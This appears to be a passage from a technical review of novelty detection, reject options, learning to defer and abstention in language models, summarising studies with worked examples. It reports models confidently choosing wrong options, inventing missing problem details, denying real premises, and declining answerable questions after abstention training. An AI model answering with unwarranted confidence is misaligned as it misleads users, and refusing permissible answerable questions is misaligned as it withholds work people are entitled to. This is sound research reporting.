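Fₘ(s) = (1 − α) × F₀(s) + α × Fₐ(s), so Fₐ(s) = [Fₘ(s) − (1 − α) × F₀(s)] / α.

Suppose α is 10%, and 95% of the clean examples and 86% of the mixed ones score at or below some threshold. We can calculate the share of novel insects at or below it without identifying any of them. That share is (0.86 − 0.9 × 0.95)/0.1, or 5%, so an alarm for scores above the threshold catches the other 95%.

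Dividing by α magnifies sampling errors. If the true figure for the mixed sample were 86.5%, the threshold would miss 10% of the novel insects. With a target of 95% detection, the theorem requires about 315,000 clean examples and as many mixed ones to guarantee at least 90% with 95% confidence when α is 10%, and about 35 million of each when α is 1%. Liu and colleagues found these numbers pessimistic. In one simulation with α at 10% and a target of 98%, 10,000 examples of each kind were enough to detect 97.5% on average.

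The method guarantees the detection rate even for a bad detector, but it doesn't limit false alarms. A detector no better than guessing would have to reject about 95% of the known insects to catch 95% of the novel ones. On six standard datasets without photographs, the false-alarm rate ranged from 3.6% to 26.9%, and it was higher on images. The method still works if developers know only an upper limit on α, provided the detector doesn't systematically rank novel inputs as more familiar than known ones. However, overstating α by at most one percentage point raised the false-alarm rate by 1 to 34 points.

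Future novel inputs must also come from the same distribution as those in the mixed sample. This assumption is reasonable for a stable insect population, but Liu and colleagues exclude adversarial settings, where someone can change the inputs in response to the detector.

Guarantees also require the mix of known inputs to stay the same. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) compares harmless drift, in which rare but familiar inputs become more common, with an influx of novel inputs that look exactly like those rare ones. Both produce the same unlabelled stream, so no amount of unlabelled data can distinguish them. According to the paper, a detector that keeps updating a collection of suspected outliers may also add unusual familiar inputs to it during a stretch with no novel ones, and then start rejecting similar familiar inputs.

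### Permission to abstain

*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) makes no assumptions about where the test inputs come from, so even an adversary with full knowledge of the system may choose them. Its algorithm takes labelled training examples and the whole unlabelled test set, and returns a classifier that abstains on some inputs. The algorithm guarantees few wrong answers on the test set and few abstentions on inputs like the training data.

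The guarantee requires the correct labels to follow some rule from a family with a finite VC dimension. Suppose the rule is "yes" inside one interval and "no" outside it, and the training labels are "no" at 1 and 7 and "yes" at 3 and 5. Every interval that fits these labels gives "no" for 100, so a classifier can safely answer "no" even though 100 is far from the training data. Some of these intervals contain 6 and others don't, so the classifier should abstain on 6. If the true rule could be anything, the training data would not determine the label of either 6 or 100.

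This limits what the guarantee means for novel classes. If the input is the letter B, "Is this an 8?" has a correct answer (no), but "Which digit is this?" doesn't. A developer therefore has to define the task so that every possible input has a right answer.

The guarantee limits abstentions only on inputs like the training data. If every test input is unfamiliar, the classifier may reject them all without violating the guarantee, and someone else must then handle them. Guarantees for agents that can ask a mentor for help similarly rely on handing cases to the mentor. Goldwasser and colleagues' main algorithm also needs the test inputs in advance, so it suits a laboratory with a batch of scans better than a car that must respond to each image as it arrives, though they give some guarantees for inputs that come later.

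## Reject and deferral outputs trained on the model's own errors

A second family of reject options accounts for the time and money it takes someone else to handle an input when the classifier abstains. Developers train these options on the known classes, without outliers, to pick out inputs that the classifier tends to get wrong. Many of the methods add one extra output to the network, which can look just like an unknown class but estimates how likely the classifier is to make a mistake on known inputs.

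### Chow's rule

Suppose a wrong answer costs 1, a correct answer costs nothing and rejecting costs c. If the most likely class has probability p, answering has an expected cost of 1 − p. Rejecting is cheaper whenever 1 − p is greater than c, so the best policy is to reject when

p < 1 − c.

This is Chow's rule, which C. K. Chow developed for character recognition in 1957 and 1970. With c = 0.2, the threshold is 0.8. Classifying a pen stroke that is equally likely to be a 4 or a 9 has an expected loss of 0.5, so the network rejects it. If the network gives a novel input a top probability of 0.99, the estimated loss is 0.01, so the network answers. The actual loss is 1, because every available answer is wrong.

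Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023), in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, derive the best rule when some inputs are outliers. Suppose the weights are 0.5 for a wrong answer, 0.1 for rejecting a known input and 0.4 for accepting an outlier, already adjusted for how common outliers are. The system should then reject when

0.5 × (1 − p) + 0.4 × p(x|out)/p(x|in) > 0.1.

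Without the second term, this is Chow's rule with c = 0.2. With it, the system should reject even an input with p = 0.99 if the density of outliers at that point is more than about a quarter of the density of known inputs. A network with an unknown class estimates this density ratio from its training outliers, while a classifier trained only on known classes has no data about it.

The top probability can't replace this ratio, because even a perfectly calibrated classifier can assign a high probability to one class for a novel input. Narasimhan and colleagues prove that in some cases no threshold on the top probability reproduces the best rule, and they note that the largest logit can fail for the same reason. Their method combines a confidence score with a separate outlier score.

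### Trained selectors

In selective classification, developers often fix the share of inputs that the system should answer, called its coverage, and then try to minimise the error rate on the inputs it answers. A bank with enough staff to check a tenth of its loan applications would aim for 90% coverage. Developers usually set the rejection threshold on held-out examples of the known classes, so the 90% applies only to applications like those.

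The simplest selector answers only when the top softmax probability exceeds a threshold. Another option is to train a separate rejector. ConfidNet, for example, is a second network that learns to predict the probability the classifier gave to the correct class. *SelectiveNet* (2019) instead builds the selector into the classifier. The network has one set of outputs for naming the class, another for deciding whether to answer, and a third used only in training. It answers when the selection output exceeds 0.5.

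SelectiveNet's loss has three parts. The first is the average classification loss on the selected examples, which rewards leaving out the hard ones. The second penalises coverage below the target, so the network can't lower its loss by rejecting nearly everything. The third trains the auxiliary outputs to classify every example, so that the features still reflect the hard ones. Suppose four examples have losses of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 2.0, and the target coverage is 75%. Selecting all four gives an average loss of 0.575. Dropping the last one reduces the average to 0.1 and still meets the target.

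Liu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Gamblers*, treat classification as betting on a horse race. The K + 1 outputs divide a stake between the known classes and an "abstain" output, which stands for money held back. A bet on the correct class y pays o times the stake, and the loss is

−log(o × p(y) + p(abstain)).

The first term inside the logarithm rewards betting on the right class, and the second gives a smaller but certain return. The payoff o has to be between 1 and K, because below 1 the best strategy is never to bet, and above K it is to bet everything.

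With two classes and a payoff of 1.25, the best strategy is to put the whole stake on "abstain" if the likelier class has a true probability of 0.8 or less, half of it at 0.9, and 5% at 0.99. Betting on a class begins at the threshold in Chow's rule with c = 0.2. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) gives a stricter decision rule, under which the model answers only if the payoff times the largest bet on a class exceeds the stake on "abstain". Here that requires a probability above 89%.

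The ideal abstention output therefore depends only on the class probabilities and adds no information about whether the input is novel. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that one could calculate this output without training. They argue that the advantage of their loss is that the network learns better features.

They do report one success with novel inputs. They trained a small network to separate two overlapping clusters of points, centred on (1, 1) and (−1, −1), then tested it on a third cluster centred on (5, −5). The abstention output rejected the new cluster about as readily as points on the border between the two training clusters. An entropy score, which measures how evenly a classifier spreads its probability across the classes, rejected the new cluster only at thresholds that also rejected most of the known data.

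However, the new cluster lies exactly on the border between the two known ones, so an ideal classifier would give them equal probability there anyway. Away from the border, at (5, 5), the odds in favour of the first cluster are about 500 million to 1, so an ideal abstention output would be almost zero. The experiment shows that the gambler's loss extended the border more accurately than ordinary training did, but it doesn't test novel inputs away from the border.

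### Whether the trained output adds anything

In 2023, Leo Feng and colleagues argued that the classifier's ordinary outputs are the best basis for choosing which inputs to reject. They took networks trained with a selection or abstention output, ignored that output and ranked inputs by the classifier's top probability. They reported clearly better results at every coverage on every dataset they tried. This suggests that such training helps, if at all, by improving the classifier, and that the extra output predicts the classifier's mistakes less well than the ordinary outputs do.

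*Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (Pugnana, Perini and colleagues, 2024) provides a broader test of 18 methods on 44 image and tabular datasets. The paper reports each method's error rate divided by the error rate of always guessing the most common class. On two-class tasks, reducing coverage from 99% to 70% lowered this ratio from 0.488 to 0.363 for an ordinary classifier with a softmax threshold, and from 0.615 to 0.564 for Deep Gamblers. An ensemble scored by its average top probability ranked first at every coverage level, but each time at least nine other methods were statistically indistinguishable from it.

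Their results partly support Feng and colleagues. SelectiveNet did significantly worse than the best methods at some coverages when inputs were scored by its own selection output, but not at any coverage when they were scored by its top class probability. A variant with an added entropy penalty did worse than the best methods with either score.

Pugnana and colleagues also showed the image classifiers pictures made of random pixels, which an ideal selector would reject. No method rejected all of them on every dataset, and on a dataset of tissue images, most methods accepted nearly all of the random pictures. An ensemble scored by entropy did best, but it still accepted an average of 46% of them at the threshold for 99% coverage and 15% at the threshold for 70%.

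Selectors can also reject one known class much more often than another. In seven datasets where the rarer class made up at most a quarter of the examples, 11 of the 18 methods more than halved that class's share among the answered cases at 70% coverage. The rarer class is often the important one, such as patients with a disease.

### Learning to defer

Chow's rule assigns a fixed cost to rejection, but the person who takes over may be better at some cases than others. Learning to defer replaces the fixed cost with the expert's record. Each training example consists of an input, its correct label and the expert's answer. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) generalise cross-entropy to a network with an extra "defer" output. For an example with correct label y, the loss is

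−log p(y) − [expert correct] × log p(defer),

where the bracket is 1 if the expert was right and 0 otherwise. The first term rewards putting probability on the correct label. The second rewards putting it on "defer", but only for cases that the expert got right.

Suppose the most likely class for some input has a true probability of 0.6, and the expert is right 90% of the time on that input. The ideal outputs are 0.6/1.9, or 32%, for that class and 0.9/1.9, or 47%, for "defer", so the system defers. In general, it defers when the expert is more likely to be right than the most likely class is. If the expert were right 80% of the time on every input, this would be Chow's rule with c = 0.2. The loss does not reward deferring an input because it is unfamiliar.

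Developers really want to minimise the number of mistakes plus the cost of consulting experts, which is too hard to optimise directly. Losses like this one are substitutes, and much of the theory concerns whether they are safe substitutes. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) study three guarantees for systems with several experts:

- Bayes-consistency means that as the substitute loss approaches its minimum over all possible models, so does the real cost.
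- Realizable consistency means that if some model of the chosen type has zero real cost, minimising the substitute loss finds one that does.
- A consistency bound limits the excess real cost for a given excess in the substitute loss, and it applies to the chosen type of model before training has reached the minimum.

The bounds hold for every data distribution, but they don't cover novel inputs, because the substitute loss and the real cost are both averages over the same distribution. An input that the training distribution never produces adds nothing to either average, so a system can satisfy all three guarantees and still answer that input with confidence. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) derives Chow's rule in a different way, but with the same limitation. It compares the data distribution with an idealised version in which inputs that the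 classifier handles badly are rarer. The idealised version only reweights the original data, so it can't include inputs that the original distribution never produces.

### Deferral in glaucoma screening

In *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?*, Wundram and Baumgartner (2025) tested how changes in the inputs affect deferral. They used 101,442 photographs of the back of the eye, about 3% of which showed glaucoma. All the methods used the same network design and had to either decide whether an eye had glaucoma or defer to a doctor.

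Two of the methods learned to defer. The one-stage method trains a single network with the loss

−α × log p(y) − (1 − α) × log[p(y) + p(defer)].

The first term rewards only the correct label, while the second rewards either the correct label or deferral, so a lower α should produce more deferral. The two-stage method first trains an ensemble, then feeds the ensemble's predictions and uncertainty measures to a small network with a "defer" output. That network's loss resembles Mozannar and Sontag's but uses a fixed weight in place of the expert's record.

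The other five methods estimated uncertainty and deferred when it exceeded a threshold. One used the softmax output of a single network, and another used the disagreement among ten networks. SWAG and a Bayesian neural network sampled multiple sets of plausible weights, while MC Dropout randomly switched off parts of the network and measured how much the prediction varied.

Wundram and Baumgartner measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on eyes with and without glaucoma, on the images that each method kept. If a method defers the right cases, its balanced accuracy should rise as it defers more. On ordinary test images, balanced accuracy rose for softmax, SWAG and the Bayesian network. For the two learned methods, it rose at first, then declined after one had deferred about 15% of the images and the other about 40%. MC Dropout's balanced accuracy fell as it deferred more.

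The two-stage method learned to defer mostly images with glaucoma, whether or not it would have classified them correctly. This is probably because, without deferral, it recognised only 44% of glaucoma cases but 98% of healthy eyes, so signs of glaucoma were a rough indicator of a likely mistake. But the glaucoma cases it missed were those it could not distinguish from healthy eyes. Deferring the recognisable cases would leave the missed ones among the images it still classified, which would explain the falling accuracy.

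The researchers then added five levels of noise and five levels of blur to the test images. Blur made little difference for most methods. Under noise, the two-stage method's accuracy fell at every deferral rate, which means it deferred images it would have classified correctly and kept ones it misclassified. With the one-stage method, changing α to encourage deferral sometimes reduced deferral. Only SWAG and the Bayesian network still behaved as intended under noise, and the Bayesian network's uncertainty values were so small and close together that choosing a threshold would be impractical.

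The evidence against learned deferral is limited to one dataset and two learned methods, and noise and blur are artificial forms of covariate shift. The test set contained only about 300 glaucoma images, so balanced accuracy becomes unreliable once a method has deferred most of them. Several of the uncertainty methods also failed under noise, so SWAG is a better candidate than uncertainty estimation in general.

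A more realistic test used photographs from a camera that had not contributed to the original dataset. The table shows performance without deferral.

| Method | Balanced accuracy, original data | Balanced accuracy, new camera | Glaucoma cases recognised, new camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.735 | 0.444 | 4% |
| Ensemble | 0.735 | 0.508 | 4% |
| SWAG | 0.766 | 0.461 | 71% |
| Bayesian network | 0.674 | 0.541 | 17% |
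| MC Dropout | 0.766 | 0.552 | 29% |
| Learned, one-stage | 0.746 | 0.548 | 58% |
| Learned, two-stage | 0.711 | 0.496 | 0% |

Guessing gives 0.5, so none of the systems was usable. Wundram and Baumgartner concluded that there was no point in examining deferral on these images. The study therefore doesn't report the most useful result for a clinic, which is whether any of the seven would have passed nearly all of these images to a doctor, as a good deferral system would have.

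### Deferral when inputs or experts change

Later work suggests that learned deferral can be less fragile than it was in the glaucoma study. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) trains a rule for passing inputs from one model to another, and reports good trade-offs between accuracy and deferral across various datasets and corruptions. However, this evidence covers only covariate shift and doesn't address new classes.

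*Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) addresses unfamiliar inputs in environmental monitoring, where a learned estimate of the risk of error can be wrongly low on a new river. It raises the estimate to at least 50% whenever an input's features are further from the training data, by Mahalanobis distance, than those of 95% of the training examples. Suppose a mistake costs 10 and a perfectly accurate human review costs 3. At an estimated risk of 5%, a review would save 0.5 on average, less than it costs, so the system answers. If the distance check raises the estimate to 50%, a review would save 5 on average, so the system defers.

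The paper calls this check a conditional fail-safe that does not guarantee robustness. It can't help if the relationship between inputs and labels changes while the inputs look the same, or if the features don't reflect the change, as with the network that gave dogs the same features as cats.

Other recent work allows the expert's accuracy to change over time. In one study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared fell from 83% in the early morning to 72% in the late morning. In *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) therefore make the "defer" output depend on time and on the expert's recent answers. They tested this on CIFAR-10 with simulated experts whose accuracy followed that of three real annotators. For the annotator with the largest gain, the system's accuracy rose from 90.4% to 93.7%. Most of the improvement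 came from learning the usual pattern of decline, since withholding all feedback about the expert's answers lowered accuracy by at most 0.36 percentage points. They assume that the classification task itself stays the same, so their method can adapt to a tired radiologist but isn't designed for an unfamiliar disease.

Online methods continue to learn during use. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for settings where the available experts can change, an adversary may choose the inputs, and the system learns only whether the answer it used was correct. The method's expected regret, its total loss minus that of the best fixed rule in hindsight, is guaranteed to grow at most in proportion to T^(2/3) over T decisions. The bound on average regret per decision therefore shrinks towards zero, but reducing it tenfold takes a thousand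 times as many decisions.

Unlike the earlier guarantees, this one covers a changing stream of inputs, but it has strong conditions. The rules it compares are linear, and every input must have one of the known labels, drawn according to a fixed relationship between inputs and labels. Regret is also measured only relative to the best linear rule, so if no linear rule can tell when to defer an unusual type of input, the system can mishandle every input of that type and still have low regret.

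Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026), in *A Query Is Not a Commitment*, extend online deferral to numerical predictions and learn to correct an expert's answers. For example, a weather forecaster who always predicts temperatures that are too high can still be useful once the system learns to subtract the bias. Under assumptions that include bounded errors and linear models of risk, regret over T predictions grows at most in proportion to √T × log(T + 1). The system learns the true outcome after every prediction, which is realistic for tomorrow's temperature but often not for a diagnosis. It can also learn about a new kind of input only after handling some examples of it, so the bound does not guarantee a good result on the first one.

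## When language models should answer "none of the above" or "I don't know"

A language model writes by repeatedly choosing the next token, a word or part of a word, from a fixed vocabulary. It does this with softmax, as a digit classifier does, but it can already decline to answer by writing "I don't know." The hard part is getting it to do so when it should.

### Reasons to decline

Language models have at least three reasons to decline to answer, and each calls for a different response. The first is that the model may lack a fact that people know, such as a rule added to a game after the model's training ended. Looking up the fact would solve this.

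A question may also be unanswerable as asked. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a dog owner who has a prescription for 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram and asks how much to give, without mentioning the dog's weight. A model can't work out the dose from medical knowledge alone, but it could ask for the weight.

Finally, a question may have an answer but lie outside the model's competence, so the model's usual method gives a wrong result. This case is the closest counterpart to a novel input and the hardest to notice, since the model may be as confident as it is when it's right. The sensible response is to pass the question to someone else.

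Most tests cover the first two cases. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) treats ambiguous questions, gaps in knowledge and safety refusals as separate kinds of abstention. A safety refusal differs from the other two because the model may be able to answer correctly.

### Options, tokens and training examples

The unknown category takes three main forms in language models. The simplest is an option written into the prompt, such as "None of the above", which plays the same role as the 151st intent in a chatbot. Developers choose no training examples for it and rely on what the model has already learned, which may not be much. *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found such an option in only 352 of the 14,042 questions in MMLU, a standard multiple-choice test for language models.

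"None of the above" is a claim about the options that can be correct, while "I don't know" is a statement about the speaker. For example, someone who works out that 2 + 2 is 4 can confidently reject 3, 5 and 6. *Abstain-R1* (2026) tested models on an existing benchmark after deleting "I don't know" from its answer options, because including that option made every question formally answerable.

The second form is a special token. *I Don't Know* (2024) adds one new token to a model's vocabulary and continues training on ordinary text. When the model predicts the wrong next token, training moves probability to the new one. The model's own errors serve as the examples, so no one has to collect unanswerable questions. The new token's probability estimates how likely the model is to be wrong on text like its training data, so the token resembles the "abstain" output of Deep Gamblers more than an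 unknown class.

The third form is further training, either by fine-tuning on a smaller set of examples or by reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. According to *Purging the Gray Zone* (2026), several groups build the fine-tuning set by checking which questions the model answers correctly. They then train it to answer those and decline the rest, so the training again uses the model's own errors.

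*Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (An and Xu, 2025) instead uses agreement between answers to decide which ones the model should be sure of. The model answers each question ten times and marks each answer "sure" or "unsure". A second model groups answers with the same meaning. The first model earns a reward for marking an answer "sure" if its group has at least five members, and for marking it "unsure" otherwise. If seven answers to a question about Australia's capital are "Canberra" and three are "Sydney", the model should mark the "Canberra" answers "sure" and the "Sydney" answers "unsure".

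If all ten answers were "Sydney", this reward would teach the model to be confident in a wrong answer. An and Xu add a separate reward for correct answers to discourage this. But that reward applies only to training questions, so a mistake the model makes consistently on a new kind of question will still look like knowledge.

Developers can also collect deliberately unanswerable questions, often made by deleting a necessary fact from an answerable one. These are the true counterparts of training outliers, and like outliers, they may not cover every kind of input the model should reject. For example, a model trained on sums with a missing number may learn nothing about questions that rest on a false premise.

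The proportion of unanswerable questions matters too, as it did with image outliers. In *When Silence Is Golden*, Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained small models on TimeQA, a set of questions about facts that change over time, each with a document to consult. A correct "No Answer" earned 1 point, an exactly correct answer earned 2, and answering an unanswerable question or declining an answerable one earned 0. The model rarely abstained when 12.4% of the questions were unanswerable, but abstained on every question when 50% were.

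The reward probably explains both results. If 12.4% of questions are unanswerable, a model that always abstains earns 0.124 points per question, and it could earn as much by answering everything and getting 7% of the answerable questions exactly right. At 50%, always abstaining earns 0.5 points, and matching that would require getting half of the answerable questions exactly right. (Partly correct answers also earned something, which lowers both figures.)

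The choice of examples matters as well as their number. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, estimated which fine-tuning examples most affected abstention in four models with one to seven billion parameters. They then replaced the answers to 2.5% of the examples with statements such as "I cannot provide a reliable answer". Abstention rose more when they chose the examples by estimated influence than at random.

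### Removing the correct answer

The most direct test of "none of the above" is to replace the correct option with that phrase in a multiple-choice question that a model can answer. Tam and colleagues did this with 28 models on suitable MMLU questions. Average accuracy was 0.738 on the original questions, 0.674 when "None of the above" replaced a wrong answer, and 0.350 when it replaced the correct one. In the last case, DeepSeek-V3's accuracy fell from 0.908 to 0.657 and Claude 3 Haiku's from 0.802 to 0.206, below the 0.25 expected from guessing.

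People find such questions harder too. In an earlier study that Tam and colleagues cite, students' average score fell from 0.614 to 0.418 when "None of the above" was correct. Some of the models' errors may be defensible. For example, if the correct answer is "a fetus", removing it leaves "an embryo", which is nearly right. Tam and colleagues tried to exclude such questions using GPT-4o, but its judgements matched human ones on only 72.4% of a sample.

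The drop ranged from 18% in college mathematics to 66% in business ethics. Tam and colleagues suggest that a model solving a mathematics problem works out the answer first and then looks for it among the options. In business ethics it has to compare the options with one another, so one of them always comes out best.

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *When No Answer Is Correct*, ran a similar test with questions about videos. On the Video-MME benchmark, eleven models answered 52% to 69% of the original questions correctly. When "None of the above" replaced the correct answer, they chose it 8% to 41% of the time. When the models had neither that option nor any hint that the answer might be missing, none of them pointed out the problem more than 2.4% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best result, choosing "None of the above" for 60.6% of questions on a second benchmark.

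Wang and colleagues also examined the probabilities that six of the models assigned to each option. "None of the above" usually got almost no probability, while the wrong option that the model chose got nearly as much as its chosen option had in the original test. This is the same failure as the letter B being classified as an 8 with 93% probability, except that these models had a "none of the above" option.

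The odds of a model choosing "None of the above" were roughly three to five times higher on questions it had originally answered correctly, but even then it usually chose a wrong option. Showing the models more frames from each video raised their accuracy but made them worse at detecting that the correct answer was missing. With Gemma 3 12B, going from 8 to 16 frames cut detection from 24.5% to 18.4% when the model could reply "none" in its own words. Repeating one frame to reach 16 left detection at 23.3%, so the extra content seems to matter more than the longer input. The additional footage may contain more that fits a wrong option.

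The models in the video study were mostly small, and they usually answered without reasoning first. Asking Qwen3-VL to check each option in turn raised its detection rate from 17.4% to 48.2%. It also lowered accuracy on the original questions from 67.0% to 63.9% and made the answers more than a hundred times longer.

### Penalties for wrong choices

In *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, Kim and Jung (2026) gave nine models 1,118 mathematics questions with the correct option removed. The models reasoned step by step and had instructions to reply "ABSTAIN" if no option was valid. The instructions also included the scoring, which was 4 points for a correct choice, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining.

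Abstention rates ranged from 47.8% for GPT-4.1 nano to 90.1% for Gemini 3.0 Flash, far better than in the earlier studies. Kim and Jung also looked at only the questions a model had answered correctly in every run of the original test, to exclude those it couldn't solve. GPT-5 still chose a wrong option on 10.2% of these, Claude Sonnet 5 on 19.4% and GPT-4.1 nano on 45.5%.

Changing the penalty for a wrong choice made almost no difference. GPT-5 mini's error rate on questions it could solve was 13.1%, 12.8% and 13.2% with penalties of 0.5, 1 and 2 points. All three penalties are mild. A correct choice earns 4 points, so guessing raises the expected score whenever an option has more than an 11%, 20% or 33% chance of being right, respectively. A model that has worked out the answer and can't find it among the options should give each option a probability well below all three thresholds, so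 the remaining errors probably come from models that are confident in a wrong option or are little affected by the scoring.

The prompt's wording had a much larger effect. Gemini 3.0 Flash chose a wrong option on 31.2% of the questions it could solve when the prompt mentioned only the penalty, and on 9.1% when the prompt also said that there might be no valid option. Outside mathematics, the models did worse even with that warning. On a set of 340 questions from many subjects, GPT-5 mini chose a wrong option on 42.2% of those it had reliably answered before.

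### Current models on Arctic research

*Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (Wilcox, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested eight recent models at high reasoning effort on 194 questions drawn from research papers about the Arctic. Each question had an explicit option to abstain. One version included the correct answer, and the other replaced it with a false option. The table shows how often five of the models abstained.

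| Model | Correct answer present | Correct answer removed |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Astra | 63.0% | 74.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 48.5% | 51.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36.1% | 46.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.4% | 10.3% |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol | 0.2% | 2.1% |

Across all eight models, removing the answer raised abstention by only 5.05 percentage points on average. Only the changes for Astra and Fable 5.1 were statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The models differed far more in how often they answered at all. Claude Sonnet 5 had a high abstention rate, which on its own would have made it look good at detecting a missing answer.

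A model that doesn't know a finding can't notice its absence, which explains part of the small shift, but not all of it. Astra's scores imply that when the correct option was present, it chose that option about 34% of the time and a wrong one about 3% of the time. When the correct option was removed, it chose a wrong one 26% of the time. So in roughly two-thirds of the cases where it would have been right, it seems to have chosen a wrong option instead. The questions may also contain errors, because language models wrote and checked them and no Arctic scientist reviewed them.

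### AbstentionBench and the effect of reasoning

Multiple-choice tests cover one narrow kind of unanswerable question. AbstentionBench contains more than 35,000 unanswerable questions of six kinds, drawn from 20 datasets. A question may have no known answer, rest on a false premise, concern events after a model's training, depend on personal opinion, lack necessary background detail, or leave the user's intention unclear. A language model classifies each reply as abstaining or not, and its labels matched human labels 88% of the time.

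Kirichenko and colleagues tested how well 20 models, including GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, abstain from answering. Abstention ranged from nearly perfect on one set of questions with no known answer to almost zero on MediQ, a set of medical questions. It hardly varied with size among Llama models from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters. More accurate models tended to abstain better on arithmetic problems with missing information, but worse on questions about recent events.

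Kirichenko and colleagues also compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1, with the ordinary models from which they were made. Reasoning training, which teaches a model to work through a problem at length before answering, lowered abstention by 24% on average, even on mathematics and science questions. Letting s1.1 reason for longer made it more accurate but did not improve its abstention, which got worse on one dataset. The models often expressed doubt while reasoning but still gave a definite answer.

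Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the training reward is responsible. If a correct answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0, a guess with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.05 on average, while "I don't know" earns 0. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) instead rewards a model for abstaining and states the size of that reward, from 0.2 to 0.8, in the prompt. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, a reward of 0.6 for abstaining means the model should answer only when its chance of being right is above 60%, which is Chow's rule with the threshold given in the prompt.

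Two reasoning models from early 2025 are a small sample. *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) made a cleaner comparison using 13 newer models whose reasoning can be switched on or off without changing the weights. The questions were about features added to the game Minecraft after the models were trained. Reasoning significantly lowered correct abstention in eight models and raised it in none.

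Much of the change came from what Thakur and colleagues call premise denial. When they asked about copper horse armour, a real item added in 2025, Qwen3 32B answered that no such item existed and that it would therefore provide 0 armour points. The correct figure is 4. The model treated its list of items as complete, as a classifier without an unknown class has to. Thakur and colleagues count such replies as failures because the model had no grounds for the denial. A more lenient rule that counts them as abstentions changes the finding about reasoning, so studies of reasoning models may disagree partly because they define abstention differently.

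Across all 27 models in the study, correct abstention had no significant link with size or release date, although larger models answered more accurately. Supplying five passages from an older version of the game's wiki raised average correct abstention from 17.1% to 56.4%, perhaps because the passages didn't mention the item in question. Letting the model search up to two more times then lowered it to 46.4% and barely improved accuracy on answerable questions. Like the extra video frames, the extra searches gave the model more material for a wrong answer. In one case, GPT-OSS 120B correctly declined a question about a creature called a Sulfur Cube, then searched again, found a passage about Magma Cubes and answered from that.

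### Whether trained abstention transfers

Zhou and colleagues trained models on the easier part of TimeQA and then tested them on unanswerable questions from three other datasets. HellaSwag questions call for the most sensible continuation of a passage, and SQuAD questions are about a supplied text. The table shows the share of unanswerable questions on which each model abstained.

| Model | Training | HellaSwag | MMLU | SQuAD |
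|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | None | 15% | 8% | 83% |
| | Fine-tuning | 18% | 12% | 69% |
| | Reinforcement learning | 2% | 3% | 1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | None | 3% | 7% | 13% |
| | Fine-tuning | 14% | 17% | 69% |

Reinforcement learning had produced the best answers on TimeQA, but it almost eliminated abstention on other datasets. Fine-tuning did better. The larger model's gain on SQuAD is an exception to the poor transfer, which makes sense because SQuAD, like TimeQA, supplies a text that may or may not contain the answer. But the model also declined 330 answerable questions there, up from 19.

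Transfer looks better when the new questions are unanswerable for the same reason as the training ones. An and Xu trained Llama 3 8B on one set of factual questions and tested it on others, where it again had to recognise gaps in its own knowledge. With R-Tuning, which trains models to decline questions they got wrong, accuracy on the TriviaQA quiz dataset fell from 68.4% to 26.3%, mostly because the model declined questions it could have answered. With An and Xu's reward for agreement between answers, accuracy was 61.7%, and the model also recognised its mistakes more reliably. Agreement can be measured for any factual question, whereas a list of failed questions may teach a model only which topics to avoid.

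Tam and colleagues found partial transfer when they trained a model to answer "None of the above". They trained Llama 3 8B on MMLU questions with and without the correct option, keeping only questions that the model got right on some attempts and wrong on others. This excludes easy examples, much as mining does for image outliers. When "None of the above" was correct, accuracy rose from 0.285 to 0.577 on MMLU and from 0.182 to 0.389 on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. When it was a wrong option, accuracy fell from 0.641 to 0.547 on MMLU and from 0.390 to 0.300 on GPQA. Part of the improvement therefore came from the model being more willing to choose "None of the above", whether or not it was correct.

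Models released specifically for their ability to abstain show the same trade-off. Thakur and colleagues found that one of them, Trust-Align 3B, correctly abstained on 89.3% of unanswerable Minecraft questions, compared with 35.7% for the model it was built from, but attempted only 43.6% of the answerable ones. Abstain-R1 and a larger Trust-Align model also abstained correctly more often but attempted fewer answerable questions. None of the three clearly achieved a better balance than ordinary models.

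A threshold for abstaining may transfer to new datasets less well than the score it is applied to. *You Only Pass Once* (2026) trained a small classifier to decide when a seven-billion-parameter model should abstain. On a dataset absent from training, one version's score still separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an AUROC of 0.934, but its abstention decisions were less useful because the threshold learned on one dataset did not suit another. Another version scored 0.744 on HellaSwag, below the 0.784 that the original model reached with a calibrated prompt and no abstention training.

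### Signals inside the model

A model may detect that a question is flawed and still answer it. In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave five reasoning models 1,000 mathematics problems that were unsolvable as written, for instance because they used an undefined operation. The prompt included the option to reply "I don't know". In some responses, the models made up the missing detail, such as a delivery charge that the problem never mentioned. In others, they repeated the same reasoning until they reached the length limit.

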